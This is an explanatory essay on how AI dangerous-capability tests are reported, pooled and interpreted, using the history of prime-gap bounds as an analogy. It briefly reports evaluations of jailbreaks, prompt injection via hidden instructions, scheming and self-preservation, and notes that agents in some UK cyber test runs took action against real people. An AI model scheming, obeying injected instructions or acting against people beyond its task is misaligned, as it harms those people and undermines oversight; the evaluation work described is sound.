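Developers usually publish test results in model reports, also called system cards or model cards, when they release a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), presents the most detailed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM's first version has 28 criteria and covers question-based tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum.

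| What a shared table needs | What STREAM asks developers to report |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which version they tested, and whether it was the one they released |
| Elicitation effort | Prompts, tools, fine-tuning, and limits on time and text length |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs and a confidence interval or similar measure |
| Assumptions | Limits of the test, and what evidence would have changed the conclusion |
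| Expiry date | None, though they should predict near-term performance |
| Retractions | None |

STREAM also asks developers to state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before the test. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, they can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

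*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counts the 28 criteria as 23 because some are alternatives. Eight of these were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were at best partly met. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. These gaps are serious because a reader needs the last two to judge a claim that a model lacks an ability.

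Individual reports did worse than this combined score. For any single test, the Gemini report met, at least partly, no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the Claude report no more than 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test but only 8 of 22 for another.

Each entry needs the exact version of the test, because the version can change the apparent result. OpenAI tested o3 and its earlier model o1 on solving problems in virology laboratories, and both scored 59%. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had probably hidden a real improvement. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published it only after the o3 report came out.

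Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. But the virology comparison is biased in the model's favor because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the results can't show whether developers have since adopted the standard. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on tests by outside organizations as inconsistent and cites analyses that found a decline in quality.

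Newer proposals cover a wider range of tests. *EvalCards* (2025) criticizes ordinary model cards for not requiring developers to link each ability to the test, prompts and scoring method they used. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that draws on published results and scores how completely developers have reported them. A high score from this system or STREAM doesn't mean that the test was thorough, because a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a weak test.

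Any registered user of the Polymath wiki could add a value to the prime-gap table or strike one out, while only the developer can revise its own model report. If an outside evaluator gets a higher score or finds that the model cheated, that result goes into a separate document, and readers of the original report may never see it. Developers are unlikely to let competitors edit their safety claims, so a shared table would probably need an independent body to decide which entries to accept or retract.

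## Combining test results from several evaluators

The maintainer of a shared capability table would have to decide how to combine results from different evaluators. Government institutes and AI companies have tried testing models together, so there is some evidence on how comparable their results are. Even comparable results are risky to combine, because counting every evaluator's failed attempts can make a model look safer than the most skilled evaluator found it to be.

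### The government institutes' joint exercises

Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members run joint exercises to work out how to test models consistently. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

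The third exercise dealt with agents, AI models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced it in July 2025. Every current member except the United States took part. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe its two strands and refer to the models by letters instead of names.

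| | Fraud and data leaks | Cyberattack skills |
|---|---|---|
| Lead institute | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Who ran the main tests | Singapore | United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office |
| Models | A (larger, closed) and B (smaller, open) | E and F (both open) |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 40 from Cybench and 79 from Intercode |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 10 |
| Measure | Share of tasks handled safely | Share of attempts that succeed |

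Some tasks in the first strand were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and an agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless but easy to get wrong, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. Model A handled between 33% and 57% of the tasks safely, depending on the language, and Model B between 14% and 35%. With so few tasks, a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

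Singapore ran both models in every language, so the institutes differed mainly in how they translated the tasks and graded the results. Two further AI models acted as judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Some human graders always chose pass or fail, while others were more willing to mark a case as impossible to assess. They could also reasonably disagree about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The report even gives two figures for Model A's result in English, 57.1% in the Canadian appendix and 60% in the French one.

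A good safety score could also come from a lack of ability. When an attacker had hidden instructions in material the agent was reading, both models scored better on safety in Farsi than in English. The Canadian evaluators attributed this to the models being worse at using tools in Farsi, because the models often started a harmful task but failed to finish it. The evaluators expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

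### What changed the cyber results

The cyber strand is closer to a test of dangerous capabilities. Its tasks were capture-the-flag challenges. The three institutes started with the same set-up, then each changed different settings. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. In one comparison, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F's success rates were 56.5% and 8.2%.

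Changes to the prompts and tools had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis. When evaluators raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%, while Model F's changed little. (The report's list of key findings swaps the two models.) An evaluator who used one high temperature for both models would have underestimated Model E.

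Model E used up its token allowance in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million barely raised its success rate. It tended to repeat a plan that had already failed, while Model F was more likely to give up.

Seah and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the average success rate stopped shrinking noticeably after about five attempts per task. That is useful for comparing averages, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all may need many more attempts. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, so a single attempt could easily have missed its ability to do them.

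Some failures had little to do with the models. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. Four out of ten attempts at Task 79 failed because the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py". In Task 7, an agent tried to download a file that opened normally in a web browser, but the test environment couldn't reach it. Each model failed all ten attempts at that task. Seah and colleagues think more capable models would probably have found ways around such faults, but accept that the success rates may be too low. If five institutes had used the same environment for Task 7, they could have recorded fifty failures per model and learned very little about either model's abilities.

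### Joint work by the institutes in 2026

The third exercise led to a smaller one by the Singaporean and Korean institutes. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how the two institutes tested whether agents could complete ordinary multi-step work, such as customer service, without leaking sensitive data. Singapore AISI reports that they chose this topic because agents in the third exercise had trouble handling such data even when nobody was attacking them.

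In July 2026 the Network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under this guidance, evaluators should always grade different models' answers in the same way. But they shouldn't always use the same prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about what another can do.

If every evaluator in a joint test uses the same method, they can add up their attempts and measure that method's success rate more precisely. If they use different methods, they are more likely to find one that works, but they can't simply add up the results. A joint test can both search for a working method and measure its success rate this precisely only in separate stages.

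The guidance leaves most questions about testing agents to other documents, although its general advice often applies to them too. An AI system that carries out a cyberattack is an agent, so the Network has yet to cover one of the most important cases in detail. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will pay particular attention to agents in their next round of guidance. (UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

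### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

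Most of the tests measured how the models tend to behave, not the most they can do. OpenAI's covered four areas:

| Area | Example of a test | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Following the right instructions | Keep a password secret from the user | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores on one such test |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals) | 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 versions | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models |
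| Avoiding false statements | Give facts about real people without looking them up | The Claude models made few errors but refused up to 70% of questions |
| Scheming | 13 scenarios, with 100 runs of each | There was almost no difference between the two companies' models |

OpenAI warned that these weren't exact comparisons, partly because it knew its own models much better. It had developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models. In another test, people had searched for conversations that led particular OpenAI models to break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. The Claude models did well, but a search aimed at Claude might have found other weaknesses.

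After checking many of the jailbreak results by hand, OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models came from mistakes by the automatic grader. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed, but the grader failed Opus 4 for redirecting the landlord to lawful criteria such as income and rental history.

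A fair comparison could also mean testing a model without its usual protections. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", which takes priority over what the user writes, but the Claude models had no similar feature. OpenAI left these messages out of its main comparison. In a test where the model had to act as a math tutor without revealing answers, adding a developer message raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75.

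Anthropic examined OpenAI's models for behavior such as helping with misuse, trying to preserve themselves and agreeing excessively with users. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini behaved much like its own models but was concerned about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) includes o4-mini among the models that were more willing to help with misuse.

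The exercise gave each company scenarios it might not have thought of. OpenAI found Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" useful for this reason. It also suggested that more standardized testing software would make future exchanges easier. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the companies have also come close to such a deal.

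In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), the research group Transluce describes a plan for a different arrangement, in which its staff would work inside OpenAI for six weeks and review the company's own tests for behavior such as deception. This could reveal faults in the tests that another set of scores would not show.

### What 300 failures show

Suppose evaluators have solved these problems and agree on a task, a grading method and a way of eliciting the model's abilities. All the numbers in the following example are illustrative. An evaluator gives a model 300 attempts at a simulated break-in, and every attempt fails. If the true chance of success per attempt is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting it equal to 5% gives

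p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If the true success rate were 1% or more, an evaluator would see 300 failures in a row less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 1% a 95% upper limit on the success rate. After n failures in a row, this limit is roughly 3/n when n is large.

The same calculation applies to OpenAI's scheming tests. A model that never schemed in 100 runs of a scenario could still have a scheming rate of up to about 3% in that scenario. The range is much wider with only ten attempts, so a model that fails a task all ten times could still have a success rate of up to 26%.

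Now suppose five evaluators each make 300 attempts and every attempt fails. Pooling the 1,500 failures lowers the upper limit on the tested method's success rate from 1% to about 0.2%. The limit applies only to that method, and the model might succeed more often with a better one.

### When evaluators can add up their attempts

The figure of 0.2% holds only if the evaluators test the same version of the model, draw their tasks from the same distribution, elicit the model's abilities equally well, and make independent attempts.

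The first condition can fail even when everyone uses a model with the same name. NAAIMES warns that companies serving the same model may set different limits on text length or run it at lower numerical precision, which can change its abilities. Evaluators should therefore record who provided the model and investigate any large difference from published scores.

A combined success rate can be meaningless when evaluators use different tasks. Model E's success rate was more than six times as high on Intercode as on Cybench, so a combined rate would depend mostly on how many attempts came from each. If four evaluators used very hard tasks and a fifth used realistic ones, pooling their results could hide the fifth's.

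Evaluators can easily overestimate how independent their results are. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model either always succeeds at a task or always fails. The repeated attempts then add no information, so the evaluator has only 30 independent results. With no successes, the upper limit on the share of similar tasks that the model can do is about 9.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent attempts would give. If the other four evaluators use the same 30 tasks, the limit is still 9.5%. Real tasks lie between this case and full independence. Model E, for example, had mixed results on 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks and either always succeeded or always failed on the other 40.

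### One evaluator elicits better

Suppose the conditions on the model, the tasks and the attempts hold, but elicitation differs. Four evaluators use standard tools and have no successes. The fifth fine-tunes the model, builds better tools and gets two successes in 300 attempts. To find the upper limit for the fifth evaluator's method, we set the chance of two or fewer successes equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 + 300p(1 − p)^299 + 44,850p²(1 − p)^298 = 0.05.

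The solution is about 2.1%. The table compares this with the limits from the other results.

| Result | Observed success rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| No successes in 300 attempts | 0% | 1.0% |
| No successes in 1,500 attempts | 0% | 0.20% |
| 2 successes in 300 attempts | 0.67% | 2.1% |
| 2 successes in 1,500 attempts | 0.13% | 0.42% |

These are one-sided 95% upper limits. The top of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 2.4% and 0.5% for the last two rows.

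If the evaluators combine all their results, they have two successes in 1,500 attempts and an upper limit of 0.42% on the success rate. But the fifth evaluator observed a success rate of 0.67%, so the combined limit is lower than the best estimate for the strongest method. The true rate for that method could easily be 1%. At that rate, the fifth evaluator would see two or fewer successes 42% of the time.

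The combined limit only bounds how often the model succeeds when someone chooses one of the five methods at random. An attacker who knows about the fifth method has no reason to use the others. The evaluators could also lower the combined limit as far as they liked by adding weak tests. If 95 more evaluators each failed 300 times using standard tools, there would be two successes in 30,000 attempts. The limit would drop to about 0.02%, even though the fifth evaluator's method would work just as well as before.

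Choosing the smallest of the five separate limits, 1%, would also be wrong. Mathematicians could always use the smallest proved bound on H_1 because every bound concerned the same number. Here each limit concerns a different method, and the evaluators want a limit for the best one. They can safely use the largest, 2.1%. It is at least as high as the limit for whichever method is truly best, so it has at least a 95% chance of covering that method's true rate.

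One drawback of this rule is that a sixth evaluator could raise the largest limit to 26% by making only ten attempts with another method and failing each time. The group could reasonably leave this result out if the sixth method was clearly weaker than the fifth, but that is a judgment about elicitation, and they should say so.

The two successes don't prove that the fifth method is better either, because if all five methods were equally good, both successes would go to the same evaluator one time in five. The evaluators have a better reason to single out the fifth method if, according to their records, it used everything the other four used and more.

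The five evaluators can settle the matter by all using the fifth method on new tasks. If its true success rate is 0.67%, they should see about ten successes in 1,500 attempts, which would give an upper limit of about 1.1%, roughly half the current limit for the strongest method. The tasks need to be new because the fifth evaluator may have adjusted the method to suit the old ones. NAAIMES calls the failure to separate the tasks used to develop a method from those used to test it one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

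### Ten thousand attempts

A limit of 0.2% per attempt may offer little protection, because attackers can use software to try thousands of times. At a success rate of 0.2%, 10,000 independent attempts would produce 20 successes on average, and at least one would be almost certain. Even at a tenth of that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 86%. At that lower rate, there would also be a 74% chance that all 1,500 attempts in the joint test fail, so the evaluators would probably never see a success.

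Safety against this many attempts requires a far lower success rate. If a developer wants at most a 5% chance of any success in 10,000 attempts, the success rate per attempt can be no more than about 0.0005%. To establish that limit with 95% confidence, the evaluators would need to see about 584,000 attempts fail in a row. At $10 per attempt, the test would cost nearly $6 million and still cover only one method.

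The harm also depends on why attempts fail. If each attempt succeeds or fails by chance, an attacker can keep trying against one company until the model succeeds. If the model always succeeds against 0.2% of companies and never against the rest, repeating an attempt on the same company doesn't help, but an attacker who tries 10,000 different companies would still break into about 20. Evaluators should report results for each task separately, so readers can see which case is closer to the truth.

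### A procedure for a joint test

Evaluators could organize a joint test in six steps.

1. **Freeze the version.** Everyone tests the same weights through the same provider, or records any differences. The developer must keep that version available until the test is over. Evaluators can't take such access for granted: Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that UK AISI might not get to test the two companies' new models.

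2. **Fix the tasks.** The group agrees on the tasks and grading rules before anyone sees results, and checks that each task is possible in the test environment. NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to improve the method and keeping 20–30% for the final test, though the right split depends on how many there are. If evaluators plan to add up their attempts, they should use different tasks from the same source.

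3. **Record effort.** Each evaluator lists the prompts, tools, fine-tuning, number of attempts and cost, including for methods that failed. They should also record whether the model had internet access. UK AISI used to give its agents access in some cyber tests because real attackers have it, but in a few runs the agents took action against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls it has since introduced. These are sensible, but a model might achieve less under them than it would for an attacker.

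4. **Report the maximum.** For each task, the group reports whether anyone got the model to succeed. It then gives the success rate and upper limit for the strongest method, after as many evaluators as possible have repeated that method on new tasks. Results from weaker methods stay in the record, but nobody adds them to the total.

5. **State the assumptions.** The group explains why it considers the attempts independent, how well the tasks represent real targets, and how many attempts an attacker could make. It also states the largest improvement it expects from methods that nobody has tried, and why.

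6. **Set an expiry date.** The group should review its claims about what the model can't do after a few months, or sooner if someone finds a better method. Newer models may need harder tasks. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network UK AISI had built.

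## Recognising when a method has reached its limit

If the best result in a joint test stops rising, the evaluators have to decide whether they have found the model's limit or only their own. Prime-gap researchers faced the same uncertainty when the bound stalled at 4,680 in 2013 and again at 246 from 2014 to 2026. Both times the bound could go much lower, though for different reasons.

### Why Zhang's method stalled at 4,680

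By late July 2013, Polymath8a's participants had little left to improve except ϖ, which measures how far past x^(1/2) the primes are known to be evenly spread. They had raised it to just under 7/600. Halving k would have required a ϖ almost 60% larger, and by then even small gains took experts weeks. The sieve weights also limited what better estimates could achieve. Even assuming the full Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had only reduced the bound on gaps to 16.

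Maynard (2013), in *Small gaps between primes*, changed the weights and left the estimates alone. The older weights depend on the divisors d of the whole product (n + h_1)...(n + h_k). Maynard's weights use a separate divisor for each factor:

w(n) = ( Σ λ(d_1, ..., d_k) )², where each d_i divides n + h_i.

For example, shifting (0, 2, 6) by n = 9 gives 9, 11 and 15. The number 15 divides their product, and the older weights treat it as a single divisor. Maynard's weights can distinguish between taking a factor of 3 from 9 and 5 from 15, written (3, 1, 5), and taking the whole 15 from the last number, written (1, 1, 15). This gives much finer control over which n count most.

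The idea had been available for years. Atle Selberg had suggested similar weights for the twin prime problem, and Goldston and Yıldırım had tried a version in which every d_i had to be small. Maynard dropped that restriction and limited only the product of the d_i.

### The quantity M_k

To choose good weights, Maynard turned the problem into one about functions. Let R be the cutoff for the product d_1...d_k, and measure each divisor on a logarithmic scale by t_i = log d_i / log R. The t_i are then at least 0 and add up to at most 1. A function F(t_1, ..., t_k) on this region determines the weights, and two kinds of integral determine how well they work:

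I = ∫ F² dt_1...dt_k

J_i = ∫ ( ∫ F dt_i )² taken over the other k − 1 variables.

I gives the total weight of all n, and J_i gives the weight of those n for which n + h_i is prime. The variable t_i drops out of J_i because a large prime n + h_i has no divisor below the cutoff except 1. If θ is the level of distribution, then

average number of primes = (θ/2) × (J_1 + ... + J_k)/I.

M_k is the largest value the ratio (J_1 + ... + J_k)/I can approach across all choices of F. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem allows any θ below 1/2, so if M_k is above 4, the average number of primes among the shifts can exceed one, and some set of shifts must contain at least two.

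We can calculate the ratio by hand for k = 2 and F = 1. The region is a triangle of area 1/2, so I = 1/2. J_1 and J_2 are both the integral of (1 − t)² from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. The ratio is (1/3 + 1/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, so M_2 is at least 4/3. A better choice of F gives about 1.386.

The older weights correspond to functions of the total t_1 + ... + t_k alone. If F is (1 − t_1 − ... − t_k)^ℓ, the ratio reproduces the earlier formula for the average number of primes. It stays below 4 for every k and ℓ, as it does for every other function of the total, which is why Zhang had to raise θ above 1/2. Maynard proved that M_k exceeds log k − 2 log log k − 2 for large k, so it grows without limit and θ no longer has to exceed 1/2. *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes* (2014) points out that the method gives bounded gaps for any positive level of distribution, though with weaker bounds.

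Polymath8a's estimates were good, but its weights used them inefficiently. Maynard found a function that showed M_105 > 4, and an admissible tuple with 105 members and width 600 gave the new bound. The older weights used only functions of the sum of the variables, and for k = 105 the best of these has a ratio of only about 3.49. To reach the same k with those weights, Polymath8a would have needed a ϖ of about 0.037, roughly three times what it had.

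The new weights also let Maynard bound the width of groups of three, four or more primes, because infinitely many shifts contain at least m + 1 primes if M_k is above 4m. With the older weights, nobody could do this for even three primes, even by assuming the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture.

### From 600 to 246

Any function F gives a lower bound on M_k, so Polymath8b's participants looked for functions, mostly polynomials, that gave larger bounds. They found that M_54 is at least 4.00223. The narrowest admissible tuple with 54 members has width 270. For k = 53, their best lower bound was 3.98621, just below the threshold of 4.

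A failed search doesn't prove that no suitable function exists, but a separate argument limits how large M_k can be. Fix all the variables except t_i, let s be the sum of the others, and define w_i = 1 − s + (k − 1)t_i. The integral of 1/w_i from t_i = 0 to 1 − s is log k/(k − 1), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

( ∫ F dt_i )² ≤ log k/(k − 1) × ∫ w_i F² dt_i.

At every point the k numbers w_i add up to exactly k. Adding the inequalities for all i therefore gives

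M_k ≤ k log k/(k − 1).

Sharifi uses a more general form of this proof. The table compares the resulting ceiling with the best lower bounds in Lewulis's tables. Lewulis's functions slightly improve on Polymath8b's for these k.

| k | Best lower bound on M_k | Upper bound on M_k | Can M_k exceed 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.937 | 3.992 | No |
| 53 | 3.990 | 4.047 | These bounds don't decide |
| 54 | 4.007 | 4.064 | Yes |

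At best, the original criterion could have worked for k = 51, which would give a bound of 252. More computing could never have made it work for k = 50. To get a bound below 252, the participants had to change the region on which F is defined.

In Polymath (2014), in *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes*, they let the total t_1 + ... + t_k go up to 1 + ε instead of 1. Normally this would fail. Since R is about x^(1/4), squaring the weights pairs divisors whose product can be as large as x^(1/2), which is already the limit of the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. To get around this, let A be the sum inside the square and let B be a similar sum that only uses divisors with total up to 1 − ε. Since (A − B)² can't be negative,

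A² ≥ 2AB − B².

In the product AB, the totals add up to at most (1 + ε) + (1 − ε) = 2, which is within the limit, and in B² they are smaller. The full A² is needed only when counting all n, prime or not, and that count allows much larger divisors. The drawback is that J_i now covers only points where the other variables add up to at most 1 − ε. For k = 50, the gain from the larger region outweighed this loss, the new ratio exceeded 4, and the bound became 246.

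### Conditional bounds and the parity barrier

If the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture is true, θ can be as close to 1 as one likes, and M_k only has to exceed 2. Maynard showed that M_5 > 2 and used the tuple (0, 2, 6, 8, 12) to get H_1 ≤ 12. M_4 is at most about 1.85, so his original region can't give a bound of 8.

Polymath8b's participants got further by assuming the generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, under which products of terms from two fairly general sequences are also evenly spread among remainder classes. This assumption allowed a larger region, which raised the four-variable ratio to 2.018 and gave H_1 ≤ 8. After more work, the three-variable ratio also passed 2. Under the conjecture, every admissible triple therefore has infinitely many shifts with at least two primes, and the triple (0, 2, 6) gives H_1 ≤ 6.

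Sieve methods can't go below 6, even with this assumption, because of the parity barrier. Every whole number above 1 has either an odd or an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three and 15 = 3 × 5 has two. A sieve uses the number of elements in a set that are divisible by each d, and these counts give almost no information about which elements have an odd number of prime factors and which have an even number.

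To prove H_1 ≤ 4, we would need infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2 or 4. Among any five consecutive numbers, at most two are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, so apart from the smallest primes there is at most one candidate pair, a and b. Call a number odd or even in type according to whether it has an odd or even number of prime factors. Suppose we discard every case where a and b are of the same type and count the remaining cases twice. Mathematicians expect the two types to behave like independent coin tosses, so the sieve's data should hardly change. But we have discarded every pair of primes, because a prime has one prime factor and is therefore always of odd type. An argument based only on the sieve's data would also apply to the altered set and lead to the false conclusion that it contains pairs of primes.

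With three candidates, such as n, n + 2 and n + 6, at least two must sometimes be of odd type. Each has to be of odd type about half the time to match the data, so on average 1.5 of the three are. The barrier therefore rules out a sieve proof of a bound of 4 but does not rule out a proof of 6.

The parity barrier limits a type of argument and doesn't suggest that H_1 is 6. A proof that used other information about primes could still reach 2. The barrier also doesn't explain why assuming only the ordinary Elliott–Halberstam conjecture gives a bound of 12. Polymath found no way to improve on that bound, but noted that a better sieve argument might still lower it to 6 under the same conjecture.

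### Why 246 stood for twelve years

The parity barrier was far below 246, so it can't explain why the record lasted. In the project's retrospective, Polymath says further progress seemed to require enormous amounts of computation, and the participants decided to stop. There was also a structural obstacle, which Charton, Hong and colleagues describe as a trade-off in *A new bound for small gaps between primes*. A larger region for F improves the ratio but produces larger divisors, and the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem doesn't cover divisors beyond x^(1/2).

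The estimates of Zhang and Polymath8a go beyond x^(1/2), but only for divisors made up of small primes. Using them alone would mean giving up all other divisors. The gain outweighed that loss for groups of three or more primes but not for pairs, so the proof of the 246 bound used none of Zhang's new estimates.

Stadlmann found a way to use both. If we measure divisors as powers of x, her region has two parts:

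- all points where the total is at most 1/4, which the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem can handle;
- a thin extra layer where the total is slightly above 1/4, with limits on how much of it can come from large coordinates.

The limits ensure that every divisor beyond the Bombieri–Vinogradov range still has a large factor made up of small primes. But a point from one part can pair with a point from the other, and the resulting divisor may have a prime factor as large as x^(1/4). The existing estimates didn't cover such divisors, so Stadlmann proved versions with weaker conditions.

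She also had to integrate polynomials in 49 variables exactly, since small errors could make the result wrong. Standard software sometimes needed ten minutes or more for only ten variables, and the time seemed to grow exponentially. Stadlmann replaced the integration with recursive formulas and matrix multiplication, which still took days. Her polynomials went up to degree 21, compared with 27 in Polymath8b, but she still got k down to 49, which suggested that there was more to gain.

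Charton and colleagues soon confirmed it. They kept Stadlmann's main ideas, stated the conditions on the divisors more precisely, and searched for good parameters on a computing cluster. This gave k = 45 and a bound of 212, with a ratio of about 4.0044. Much of this gain came from computing, whereas in the two years after Maynard's discovery a gain of this size would have needed a new idea about the region.

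### The idea behind 186

OpenAI's proof of 186 makes better use of how divisors combine. Expanding the square pairs a divisor D from one factor with a divisor E from the other, and the primes must be evenly spread modulo Q, the least common multiple of D and E. Earlier proofs put conditions on D and E that made each easy to split. OpenAI's conditions only ensure that Q is easy to split, so small primes in one divisor can make up for a large prime in the other.

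The main test is that every prime factor p of Q above a chosen size Y must satisfy

p³ ≤ Y × (the product of the prime factors of Q smaller than p).

With Y = 10, D = 2 × 3 × 5 × 101 fails the test on its own, because 101³ is about 1.03 million and the right-hand side is only 300. E = 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 fails too, because 11³ = 1,331 and the right-hand side is 70. But D and E have no common factor, so Q is their product, and Q passes for every prime. For p = 101, the right-hand side is now 10 × 510,510, or about 5.1 million.

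These weaker conditions allow a larger region. The outer sum A in OpenAI's version uses divisors up to about x^0.2743, and the main inner sum B goes up to about x^0.2499. Their products reach about x^0.5242, which the newer estimates can handle if Q splits well enough. A second, slightly larger inner sum takes the products just beyond the range where the paper can count all primes. There the proof replaces the number of primes with a weighted sum that never exceeds it and falls short by at most 0.002%.

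On a simplified region, the calculated average exceeds one prime by about 0.0206%. Restoring the true region lowers the average by up to about 0.0183%. The remaining margin of a little over 0.002% is enough to prove the theorem for k = 40.

OpenAI's paper points out that Polymath had proposed in 2014 to enlarge the region using divisors that split easily. The participants had also identified the obstacle, evaluating the integrals when k is around 50. Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who led the work, said in a Chinese-language interview (韩, 2026, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*) that getting to 188 had gone fairly smoothly and that the last step to 186 took the most effort. He didn't expect the record to last. Sharifi's 182 followed within days, using new estimates for the distribution of primes, with a margin of about 0.0065%.

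The table shows what made each reduction in k possible.

| Bound | k | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 4,680 | 632 | Better estimates for the distribution of primes |
| 600 | 105 | Many-variable weights |
| 270 | 54 | Better functions F |
| 246 | 50 | Larger region for F |
| 240 | 49 | A region that joins old and new estimates |
| 212 | 45 | More precise conditions and more computing |
| 186 | 40 | Conditions on the combined divisor |
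| 182 | 39 | New estimates for the distribution of primes |

### Method, effort or truth

A record can stop improving because the method is exhausted, because nobody has put in enough effort, or because the true value has been reached. The record stalled at 4,680 mostly because of the method's limits. Attempts to show that M_50 exceeds 4 failed because its true value does not exceed 4, so no function could have worked. In both cases, people working on the problem saw much the same pattern, with more work bringing smaller and smaller gains.

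The record for three primes shows what a lack of effort can look like. Let H_2 be the smallest width within which three primes occur infinitely often. Polymath8b proved H_2 ≤ 398,130 in 2014, and Stadlmann later reduced this to 396,504 with better estimates for the distribution of primes. From those two figures alone, one might have concluded that the method was nearly exhausted. In October 2026, Lewulis proved H_2 ≤ 31,140 without any of the newer estimates. He used a better family of functions,

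F = Q(1 + ε − t_1 − ... − t_k) / ((1 + at_1)(1 + at_2)...(1 + at_k)),

where Q is a polynomial and a is a constant. This form reduces an integral over thousands of variables to an integral over one, so he could work with k = 3,438. It was modeled on a function that Maynard had used in 2013. For pairs of primes, though, the same functions raised the lower bound on M_53 only from 3.986 to 3.990. One family of functions thus cut one record by a factor of almost 13 and left the other where it was.

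Someone can show that a plateau was temporary by getting past it, but showing that it is permanent requires a theorem, such as the upper bound on M_k, no matter how many attempts have failed.

AI evaluators have the same three explanations to choose from, but no such theorem. Suppose nobody can get the frozen model M past the sixth step of the simulated break-in. The problem may be the method, if better tools would get M further. It may be effort, if M passes the seventh step so rarely that nobody has made enough attempts to see it. Or M may really be unable to go further. Evaluators also have to consider a fourth explanation, that the test is broken, as with the file in the joint cyber exercise that no agent could download.

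Evaluators can rule out some explanations by changing one thing at a time. If a human expert completes the seventh step with the same tools and access, the task is possible. If ten times as many attempts bring no improvement, bad luck becomes a less likely explanation. But evaluators learn little from such checks about methods nobody has tried. A larger token allowance barely helped Model E in the joint exercise, possibly because the agent design let it keep repeating failed plans. Similarly, Polymath8a's participants would have learned little about Maynard's weights by working on ϖ for another year.

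### When a test can no longer rule out a threshold

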